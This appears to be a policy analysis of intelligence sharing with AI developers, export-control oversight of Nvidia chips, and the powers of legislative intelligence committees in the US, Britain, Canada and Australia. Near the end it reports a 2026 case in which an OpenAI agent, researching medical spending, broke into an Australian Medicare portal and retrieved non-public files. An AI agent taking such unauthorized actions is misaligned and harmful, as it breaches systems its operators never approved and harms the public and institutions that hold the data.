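David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, made more specific requests in separate testimony to the same committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he named hacking, disloyal employees and distillation as the main threats to AI laboratories. His example of a disloyal employee was Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who was secretly setting up his own company in China. In January a jury convicted Ding of stealing over 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets. Feith wanted the government to give laboratories classified warnings and help them vet staff and investigate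 incidents. In return, the laboratories would have to meet "serious standards" for controlling and monitoring access to their systems.

Feith was also concerned about companies that no agency is watching. A start-up can become strategically important within months, and he said the US government has no systematic way to notice. He proposed that the government offer such companies voluntary help at first and impose stronger obligations only if they later receive classified information or sensitive contracts.

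### Distillation as a security problem

In April 2026 the White House said it had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. According to Feith's summary, the White House accused these entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

The proxy accounts make distillation hard to detect. A developer can easily spot one account that asks a million questions, but will struggle to spot 20,000 accounts that each behave like an ordinary programmer. Feith therefore recommended stronger identity checks, limits on use, and better detection of accounts that work together through resellers.

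Suppose a developer notices that thousands of new accounts, all opened through the same reseller, are sending closely related questions. It can see the questions but not who is paying for the answers. The NSA may have intercepted a message in which a Chinese laboratory ordered the work, but it cannot see the accounts. Neither can be sure what is happening without the other's information. The developer's records are proprietary, and sharing the intercepted message could reveal the NSA's sources and methods.

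OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It recommended sharing threat information and penalizing those responsible. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, a practice that better intelligence about foreign spies would not stop.

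The companies' reports make it very likely that large-scale distillation happens. They are weaker evidence of how much of Chinese developers' success it explains, because the companies compete with those developers and would rather attribute their success to copying. The House report has a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything behind its conclusions.

China has accused the United States of much the same conduct. On December 9 a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about the CIA's briefings to AI companies. According to Stan, she replied that American intelligence agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and stolen other countries' trade secrets. She did not deny that Chinese companies distill American models.

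### The CIA's briefings on China

The Washington Post reported on December 8 that a new CIA unit gives American AI companies top-secret material on China's progress and on which American technologies Chinese spies want. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) lists the companies that a current and a former official named to the Post: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond.

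The current official said Congress had been notified. Published accounts do not specify who received the notice, when, or how much it covered. A new unit that gives top-secret material to private companies looks like a significant intelligence activity, so the CIA probably had to notify the intelligence committees in writing before the activity began. The CIA may have told only the four senior members at first. Whoever received the notice could ask for the legal basis, but the CIA did not need their approval.

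The legal basis matters because the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy", according to the Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). Under that policy, spy agencies do not give American companies foreign trade secrets to help them compete. Past presidents and agency heads reasoned that the agencies exist to protect the country, not individual businesses, and that giving stolen secrets to chosen firms would distort the domestic market. President Obama put the policy in writing in 2014, after he failed to persuade China to stop its own industrial espionage. President Biden repeated it in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance.

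The 2022 order restricts why agencies may collect information through electronic surveillance. They may not gather foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but they may gather the same secrets to protect national security. The CIA could therefore argue that it collected its intelligence to protect the country and only later found that companies could use it. It could also argue that the order does not cover what a human informant reveals. But officials told the Post that the briefings are meant to help American companies keep their lead over China. When the government treats that lead as a matter of national security, a security purpose is very hard to separate from a commercial one. The CIA declined to explain how the briefings fit the order.

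Much also depends on what the CIA passes on. Few people would object if it warned a company that Chinese agents were trying to recruit its engineers. An assessment that Chinese laboratories are short of a certain component is more useful commercially, but it need not contain anyone's trade secret. A description of a Chinese company's unpublished training method plainly would contain one. Published accounts indicate that the CIA has shared warnings and general assessments, but they do not establish that it has shared a particular company's methods.

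The American government has shared intelligence with companies before. During the Cold War, the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defense contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. Agencies also regularly brief companies on cyber threats, often without revealing the source. The comparison with defense contractors is imperfect because they were building weapons for the American government, while AI companies sell mainly to the public and compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies.

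### How section 701 would work

Section 701 of S. 4615, whose fate now depends on the annual defense bill, would give the NSA's AI Security Center 180 days to start a three-year pilot program. The center would share intelligence with companies about foreign attempts to exploit American AI systems, including theft, sabotage and distillation. It could also share information about foreign governments that use American models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. In return, companies could report what they had seen.

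The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the program as one for frontier AI developers, but the bill defines the participants differently. A "covered person" must be a US citizen, must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure they depend on, and must provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The drafters presumably meant American companies, although the citizenship requirement fits a person better than a corporation. A data center operator could qualify, but a start-up with no government customers could not, even if it were an attractive target for foreign spies, as were the companies that worried Feith.

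The requirement that a company supply the government could also affect Anthropic, whose models the Defense Department has tried to remove from its systems. The company would still qualify if any intelligence agency used its models. Section 701 prohibits the NSA from excluding a company because of its political views or those of its employees, but an administration could avoid this prohibition by canceling the company's last relevant contract.

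To protect the government's secrets, the bill would let the NSA choose participants partly for their ability to protect intelligence and their supply of cleared staff. The agency would have to write procedures for removing sensitive details from a report or lowering its classification, and rules for storing it, with audits to check that companies comply. One suggested method is a "tear line", which separates the full report from a version that more people may read. The text above the line might reveal that an informant saw a Chinese laboratory pay a certain reseller, while the company's engineers would read only the text below it, which says they should check that reseller's accounts. Most of those engineers will have no clearance, and foreign nationals generally cannot get one, so the short version may be the only one they can use.

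A company could use the intelligence "solely for" detecting, preventing or limiting malicious foreign activity. It could not lawfully use a report on a Chinese laboratory to plan its own next model. It also could not pass the intelligence to anyone except another covered person or an intelligence agency, unless the NSA authorized it. Read literally, this restriction would stop a company from sharing the intelligence with a congressional committee without the NSA's permission, although the intelligence committees could ask the NSA directly. Section 701 sets no penalty for misuse. Existing criminal laws protect classified material, but a company that misused an unclassified summary might face no penalty beyond losing its place in the program.

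Under the bill, federal, state and local public-records laws would not apply to the information companies themselves share, and sharing it would not waive trade-secret protection or any other legal privilege. A developer could therefore show the NSA how it detects distillation without worrying that a competitor might obtain the details through a records request.

The bill would also bar the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gives one covered person a competitive advantage, or a preference in government purchasing, to the detriment of another.

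### What a statute would add

The CIA's briefings suggest that agencies do not need a new statute to share intelligence with companies. The executive branch already decides who receives clearances and who may see classified material. Section 701 would mainly require the NSA to share intelligence that it can now choose to share, and would set conditions on that sharing.

| Subject | What agencies can do now | What section 701 would add |
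|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Brief cleared company staff if they choose | A duty for the NSA to run a three-year program |
| Use by companies | Set limits by agreement | A limit in statute to defense against malicious foreign activity |
| Choice of companies | Choose largely at their own discretion | A ban on favoring one covered company over another |
| Companies' records | Withhold trade secrets under existing exemptions | A specific exemption that also covers state and local laws |
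| Reports to Congress | Report significant activities under the general duty | One report on results, safeguards and participation |

The records exemption most clearly requires an act of Congress, because an agency cannot override a state's public-records law by promising a company confidentiality. Agencies could adopt most of the other rules themselves, but they could also drop those rules whenever compliance became inconvenient.

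The reporting requirement is weak. The NSA would have to send the intelligence committees only one report, at least 90 days before the pilot ended. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the NSA took the full 180 days to start the pilot, the report would not be due until about March 2030. The committees could ask for information earlier, but the NSA would not have to send a yearly list of participants on its own initiative.

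A larger gap is that these limits would apply only to intelligence shared through the NSA's pilot, not to the CIA's briefings, which raise harder questions about commercial advantage. An official who found the NSA's rules too strict could ask the CIA to brief the companies instead. If Congress wants the ban on favoritism and the limits on use to matter, it should apply them to any intelligence agency that shares secrets with AI developers.

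### The advantage to large companies

The briefings on China's progress could give the companies that receive them a commercial advantage. If Chinese laboratories spent a year on a training method and then gave up, an American company that knew this could avoid the same mistake, while a smaller competitor without the briefing might spend a year and its own money finding out. The smaller company would not know that it had missed this information. The companies that officials named to the Post already include the largest American developers.

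Helping these companies may also do less for national security than officials hope. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, argued that once models are "good enough", the advantage depends on how quickly a country puts them to use. If Estes is right, a briefing that helps a company improve its next model may benefit its shareholders more than the armed forces.

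Sharing warnings about spies and hackers raises much less concern. These warnings help a company keep what it already has, and its American competitors gain nothing when a foreign laboratory steals from it. The case for sharing them is strong, and section 701 is largely limited to such warnings.

Even so, the limit on use would be hard to enforce. A researcher who learned that a rival's method had failed could not forget it, and an audit can track who opened a document but not how they used the information. Companies could reduce the problem by sending security staff who do not design models, though the bill does not require this.

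The rule against favoritism protects only companies that qualify as covered persons, and companies with mature security and cleared staff will qualify more easily. That preference is reasonable because, if the witnesses are right that foreign spies are targeting AI laboratories, top-secret reports given to a poorly protected one could end up in China. The NSA could still offer a downgraded warning to every American developer at risk and keep the details for cleared staff at participating companies. Section 701 would let the director authorize this wider release. A yearly list of participants and rejected applicants would let the committees check for favoritism while the program was still running.

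## AI chip exports and the Nvidia briefings

Section 701 would have the NSA warn AI companies about foreign spies. In November 2026 members of Congress began asking whether anyone had warned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, about Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese citizen with whom he had a close personal relationship. American intelligence agencies suspected that she was passing information to Beijing. She had helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China in breach of export controls.

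Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating the company in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. Surveillance of Alice Huang during that investigation revealed her connection to Nvidia's chief executive, according to a New York Times report cited in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

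Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. It says that the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS), Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it several times over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Megaspeed has since opened an internal investigation (The National, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation*, 2026). The company says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025, while Singapore says she downplayed her role (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears.

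The inspections count in Megaspeed's favor if they went as the company describes. But counting the chips in a building does not show who is using them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, has cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some of that use might be legal, because it is unclear how far export law covers remote access to chips or AI models.

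### The staff briefing on November 24

The New York Times made the suspicions about Alice Huang public on October 29. Almost four weeks later, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a classified briefing to staff of both intelligence committees, according to *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026). Aides to the leaders of both chambers also attended. The officials described "in broad terms" some of what the agencies had collected and said they still did not fully understand her role, according to a Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). It is unclear whether the officials had told any members of Congress earlier.

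The officials did not dispute that she had gathered information for China, Deutscher reported. But they said they had no evidence that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, had directed her to start the relationship. Officials reportedly do not believe that she passed on any significant intelligence. Some consider her a spy, while others see her ties to Chinese intelligence as "more circumstantial". The briefers described Kang Wei, a businessman believed to be her husband, as a more significant figure who was often in touch with the spy agency.

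Prosecutors have been more cautious. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on November 12 that the Justice Department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, though the FBI was investigating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*. By December 6 the FBI was examining whether she had broken either of two laws on acting for foreign interests, according to a CBS News report relayed in Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026). Blanche said prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone at Nvidia. This is consistent with the briefing, because an intelligence agency can report a suspicion along with its doubts, while a prosecutor has to prove a particular crime.

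The officials held back the most sensitive intelligence. They also left out a classified memo about the relationship, written under Secretary of State Marco Rubio's supervision, and the aides asked for a copy. This is probably the memo that Warren and Coons say reportedly circulated among senior officials before President Trump's visit to China in May. If so, the executive branch had put its concerns in writing six months before it briefed the aides.

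The committees have a good legal claim to the facts in the memo. However, officials could remove details that would expose an informant, and the President might claim privilege over any advice on what to do.

Newspapers had an account of the briefing within a day or so. The leaks from the April briefings on AI models revealed little, but this leak revealed what the agencies thought about two people they may still have been watching. It was therefore reasonable to keep the most sensitive material out of a staff briefing, as long as some members could hear it.

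### What Nvidia told other committees

On November 5, three Republican House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang for a joint closed-door briefing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairmen were John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. They proposed November 18, but the briefing took place on December 1, without the Intelligence Committee.

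Accounts differ on why the House Intelligence Committee was not part of Jensen Huang's December 1 session. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed Crawford for excluding it. EconoTimes' *House Intelligence Withdraws From Jensen Huang’s Dec. 1 Session* (2026) reported that the committee had withdrawn its members. Himes argued that the committee's regular intelligence briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

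| Date | Audience | Form | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Staff of both intelligence committees, leaders' aides | Classified briefing by agencies | Newspaper accounts from unnamed sources |
| December 1 | House Foreign Affairs and China committees | Closed interview with Jensen Huang | Comments by participants |
| December 3 | Senate Banking Committee | Open hearing with Jensen Huang | Video, transcript and written testimony |
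| December 10 (scheduled) | House Intelligence Committee | Classified hearing with Jensen Huang | The committee's announcement |

The House interview lasted more than 11 hours. Jensen Huang denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information (Boggs and St. George, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces lawmakers, denies providing sensitive information to alleged spy*). Mast accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*).

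*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, at the Senate hearing two days later, Jensen Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He did not say that Megaspeed was one of the smugglers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips or that Alice Huang was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them.

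That last statement is about what the company believed, and the chips could have reached China anyway. Nvidia had earlier said that investigators "debunked" the claims about Megaspeed in 2025. By December, its chief executive had acknowledged that news reports raised further questions, and he promised to keep investigating. He also announced new compliance posts and a board committee on national security and export controls.

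Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to know why the government had, in her view, let Nvidia put national security at risk. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Senators could then question Lutnick, whose department had investigated Megaspeed, in a public hearing.

On December 4, Crawford announced that Jensen Huang would appear at a classified hearing before the House Intelligence Committee. Crawford said the committee also wanted to ensure that intelligence agencies were taking "appropriate steps" against foreign threats to American technology, according to the committee's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang Set to Appear for Classified Hearing* (2026). Huang had already met separately with Himes, which angered Crawford, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on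 House Intelligence Committee*.

A classified hearing lets members compare the witness's answers with what the agencies have told them. But it is unclear whether Jensen Huang has a security clearance. If he does not, members could not properly show him secret evidence and ask him to explain it.

### Powers the government already had

The government probably did not need a new law to act on its suspicions about Megaspeed. BIS could have sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a license for any further sales to Megaspeed, which is a normal use of those letters.

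Warren and Coons cited reports that officials knew of the concerns but did not try to block the sales. They also cited reports that after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials, the Justice Department took over Commerce's investigation and the investigation changed. Such a transfer can mean that investigators suspect a crime, so it does not by itself prove that anyone suppressed the case. Commerce's records would help settle the question, and Warren may be able to request some of them without Republican support, under the clause in export law that also seems to help Gregory Meeks in the House.

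Officials could also have given Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, in which the government warns someone that foreign spies may be targeting them. He testified that he never received one about Alice Huang. Officials may have had a good reason not to warn him, because a warning could have alerted people under investigation, and Nvidia had supplied the chips that investigators were trying to trace. Warren and Coons asked the administration to preserve any documents on whether to warn the company. Those documents would show whether officials weighed the risk or never considered a warning.

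### Section 709 and one export license

Section 709 of S. 4615 would give the intelligence committees an assessment before a sale instead of after a news report. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it in May, months before the Nvidia matter became public. Like section 701, it now depends on the defense bill.

The section would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the President and both committees a written assessment at least 90 days before Commerce grants a license to export AI technology. The requirement would cover model weights of American origin, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and computers in two categories of the export rules. It would also apply to licenses for reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and to any AI agreement the United States makes with a foreign government.

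Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 10,000 advanced chips, and the sale needs a license:

1. The American seller applies on January 4, 2027. Commerce begins its usual review and tells the Director's office.
2. Intelligence analysts examine Malaysia's export controls, its companies' ties to China and any suspected transfers of AI technology there. They judge how much the chips would help China and whether American agencies would quickly notice a leak.
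3. The analysts set out the likely uses of the chips, what Malaysia could do to reduce the risks, and how the agencies would check that the buyer obeyed the license.
4. The Director sends the assessment to the President and the committees on March 5, 60 days after the application.
5. Members have 90 days to ask questions. Commerce may grant the license on June 3 at the earliest.

Commerce could grant the license that day even if the assessment predicted that the chips would end up in China, and the committees could not veto the decision.

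Section 709 might not have helped with Megaspeed. If Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company did not need a license, nobody would have had to write an assessment. Even if they did need one, most of the ten subjects an assessment must cover concern the recipient country, so analysts could accurately praise Singapore's export controls without mentioning an executive whom the FBI suspected. Section 606 of the bill might be more useful in such cases. It would set up a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, and the office might examine a suspicious buyer whether or not a sale needed a license.

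### Delay, volume and commercial secrets

The seller in this example waits five months, although Commerce could do its own review during the same period. Section 709 has no waiver for emergencies and no exemption for allies. A factory in a friendly country that needed a licensed part for a chipmaking machine would face the same 90-day wait and might buy from a Japanese supplier instead.

The section sets no minimum sale size, so the number of assessments could also overwhelm the analysts. If Commerce granted 500 of these licenses a year, the analysts would need to finish about two "comprehensive" assessments every working day, and they would probably copy most of each one from the last. The bill also uses export law's definition of an export, which includes deemed exports. If Commerce controlled model weights again, a license for one foreign engineer to work with them in California might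 need its own assessment.

Exporters would also have reason to worry about their secrets, because a license file can reveal prices, quantities, customers and a data center's design. Section 709 requires an unclassified assessment with an optional classified annex. A company's price list is not normally classified, so it would seem to belong in the unclassified part. That part would not necessarily be public, and existing law limits what officials may disclose, but section 709, unlike section 701, has no specific protection for company information.

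Congress could address most of these problems and still keep the advance notice. It could set a minimum sale size, allow waivers for close allies, and let analysts keep a standing assessment of each country that they update for each new buyer. It could also require them to examine the buyer's owners and executives, and to put commercial secrets in a separate confidential annex. Analysts would then have more time for sales that deserve far more scrutiny than a spare part does, such as 10,000 chips for a little-known data-center company.

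## Intelligence committees in Britain, Canada and Australia

Legislators in Britain, Canada and Australia have weaker legal rights to information held by intelligence agencies than their American counterparts, although all three countries belong to the Five Eyes alliance and face risks from the same AI models as the United States. American officials must report significant intelligence activities to Congress without being asked. The laws governing the British, Canadian and Australian committees mostly let members request information, and ministers can refuse some requests.

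| | United States | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Party leaders in each chamber | Each chamber, from the Prime Minister's nominees | The government, on the Prime Minister's recommendation | Each chamber, from the government's nominees |
| What they may see | Intelligence activities, including planned ones | The work of eight listed bodies, with limits on operations | Security and intelligence work in any department, with exceptions | Mainly the agencies' spending and administration |
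| Who can refuse | The President, within narrow limits | A secretary of state | The responsible minister | The responsible minister |
| Who controls the published report | The committee, but the full chamber can decide if the President objects | The Prime Minister can require cuts | The Prime Minister can require cuts | The committee, after taking ministers' advice |

### What Britain's committee can demand

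Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Prime Minister nominates members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each house appoints its own. Ministers cannot serve. The members elect their chair, and in 2020 they chose someone other than the government's preferred candidate.

When the committee asks for information from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA), the agency must either supply it or report that a secretary of state has decided against disclosure. The minister can refuse on national security grounds if the information concerns sources and methods or particular operations, or if it came from a foreign government that does not consent to its release. For example, if the NSA told GCHQ how the AI model Mythos had performed against American classified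 networks, a British minister could withhold the result from the committee unless the US government agreed to its release.

A minister can also withhold any information that it would be proper to keep from an ordinary parliamentary committee. This might include a developer's trade secrets.

The rules on operations are tighter. The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine a finished operation if the Prime Minister agrees that it is of significant national interest. The committee has no right to demand information about current operations, but ministers have let it look at them "on numerous occasions", according to its *Statements*.

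Committee members can make little use of a right to request information that they don't know exists. In February 2022 the Ministry of Defence lost data on Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) did not use its statutory powers to demand the related intelligence assessments until July 2025, after ministers wrote to it about the loss.

The Prime Minister has the final say over what the committee publishes. Agencies first propose cuts to a report, and if the committee rejects one that an agency considers essential, the agency's head must appear before the committee to argue for it. The report then goes to the Prime Minister, who can require the committee to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks each cut with asterisks. It can also send the Prime Minister a separate secret report.

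British officials have accepted a different rule for papers that the House of Commons refers to the committee. In February 2026 they confirmed in writing that the committee alone would decide whether to publish such papers, and that the Prime Minister could not overrule it (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). The papers concerned Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. It is hard to see why the government trusts the committee's members to make that decision but not to decide what to publish from their own reports.

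The committee has also been short of staff. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) records that the government cut the committee's staff allocation from about 15 posts in 2013 to nine in 2024–25, while annual spending by the bodies the committee oversees rose by £3 billion. The staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee is supposed to scrutinize. In April 2026 the security minister told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and resources the committee wanted (Jarvis, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026).

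### Who oversees the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. The government moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The institute is probably still outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit. Under the 2013 Act, the committee oversees the three main agencies and any other intelligence or security work that it and the Prime Minister list in a memorandum of understanding. The committee lists two Cabinet Office units among the bodies it oversees, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, but not the institute. The institute could have come within the remit by joining one of those units, but the fact sheet does not say that it did.

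The Investment Security Unit, which reviews foreign takeovers, at one point moved into the National Security Secretariat, but the government left the Commons business committee to scrutinise it. The intelligence committee complained that the business committee could not routinely handle the secret material involved.

The intelligence committee believes it should oversee all intelligence and security activity across government, whether or not the 2013 memorandum names the body responsible. That would include at least some of the institute's work. But the government has not accepted this view, and the memorandum can change only if both sides agree. After its first meeting with a Prime Minister in more than ten years, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) announced that it and the Prime Minister would work together on the committee's remit. The Cabinet Office was still reviewing the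 memorandum in April 2026, according to Jarvis.

If the institute passes an alarming test result to GCHQ, the committee can ask GCHQ for it. Congress's intelligence committees might obtain a CAISI result from the NSA in much the same indirect way.

Ordinary Commons committees have done most of the visible scrutiny of the institute. When the government renamed it and gave it a stronger security focus in February 2025, the science secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, to explain the change. In September 2026 Onwurah asked the government which AI incidents companies had to report, in a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

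Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister gave the Commons a public account of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026). The institute itself was one of the organizations that had reported such an incident. The minister also cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Any member of Parliament could read this, whereas American legislators could not read CAISI's unpublished assessments.

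In October the institute testified to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. No statute guarantees it access to a model before release, requires companies to report incidents, or lets the government stop a release when the institute and the developer disagree about safety. The institute's access can also depend on the US government, whose June export order cut off the Anthropic models the institute was testing.

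The intelligence committee has said much less about AI. Its latest annual report includes a warning that states and criminals already use AI to increase the number and impact of cyberattacks, but the warning comes from the agencies' threat assessment and is not a committee finding. The committee's inquiry into cloud computing, which began in May 2021, might be relevant because large AI models usually run in cloud data centers. But the Prime Minister told Parliament that both the committee's report and the government's response were closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover AI (Starmer, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). There is no public record of a briefing to the committee on a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the committee does not discuss its work beyond what it publishes.

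### Canada's wider remit and weaker privilege

A 2017 statute created Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians. Its members come from both chambers of Parliament, but the committee is formally part of the executive branch. The government appoints members on the Prime Minister's recommendation, and the Prime Minister picks the chair. Members need a top-secret clearance, whereas American legislators and British committee members receive access because of the office they hold.

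Canada's statute lets its committee review national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, which suits AI oversight better than Britain's list of named bodies. Canada's AI safety institute is part of the industry department, so the committee could review the institute's security work without first negotiating a new memorandum.

Ministers can still block a review of a current operation if they decide the review would harm national security. They can also withhold certain operational secrets, but must give the committee their reasons. The committee cannot see some material at all, including cabinet secrets. The Prime Minister can order the committee to revise a report before Parliament receives it.

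Canadian members also take a greater personal risk if they disclose a secret. Section 12 of the statute prevents them from relying on parliamentary privilege, which protects what legislators say in Parliament, if they are prosecuted for it. An Ontario judge struck the section down in 2022. The province's Court of Appeal restored it in 2024, and the law professor who had brought the case took it to the Supreme Court of Canada. Under section 12, a Canadian member who revealed a classified test result in a parliamentary hearing could face prosecution, whereas the US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect Senator Warner if he did the same.

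The committee does not appear to have published a review devoted to AI, and no briefing to it on AI is publicly known. Its closest work is probably a report on how the government defends its networks, which Parliament received in 2022. The committee found that some federal organizations were not protected by the government's strongest cyber defenses and recommended extending the defenses to cover them. Wider coverage would also help against AI agents, which can try many systems until they find a weak one.

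### Australia's limits on operational matters

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security oversees agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA. The government nominates members after consulting the other parties, and each chamber appoints its own members from those nominees.

The Intelligence Services Act 2001 lets the committee review the agencies' administration and spending, but not their sources and methods or particular operations, whether past, current or planned. A minister can issue a certificate to stop a witness from giving the committee operationally sensitive information. Before the committee presents a report, it must get ministers' advice on whether any part would reveal protected material.

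Under these rules, the committee could ask what the Signals Directorate spends on testing AI models, but it would have much more trouble finding out which systems a model had broken into. It has more influence over legislation, because governments regularly send it national security bills to examine before Parliament votes.

### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case from 2026 shows how slowly news of an AI incident can travel even when nobody is trying to protect an intelligence source. An OpenAI agent, used internally without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian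 Medicare Portal*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
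| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI had sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". It reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. By September 24, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026). Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems might be affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026).

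It is less clear that OpenAI broke a legal duty by waiting. Laws on reporting breaches mostly apply to the organization that was breached. Australia's Privacy Act, for example, requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. If OpenAI was right about what its agent had reached, the Act probably did not require notification, and any duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia. It is uncertain whether some other Australian law required OpenAI to report what its own agent had done.

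It is also unclear whether anyone briefed the parliamentary intelligence committee. Services Australia is not an intelligence agency, so the committee does not oversee it. The committee does oversee the Signals Directorate, but it may not review particular operations, and any help the directorate gave with the investigation might count as one. Officials could still have offered members a private briefing. Parliament received the emails and texts after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and the minister for government services released them on November 23.

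The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the government after recording the breach, and a strict reporting deadline could have removed most of that delay. The 54 days before August 12 are harder to shorten, because OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

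The government was responsible for the last nine days, and it can fix the problem without a new statute. It could give developers an emergency contact staffed around the clock and require whoever receives a report to alert the national cyber coordinator the same day. Officials could also tell the intelligence committee then, if the government wanted members to learn of a breach before the press reported it.

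## The 2026 bills to let the government test and block AI models

Better procedures can help a government handle a company's report faster, but it may need legislation when a company refuses to cooperate. The three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

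### What a President can order without Congress

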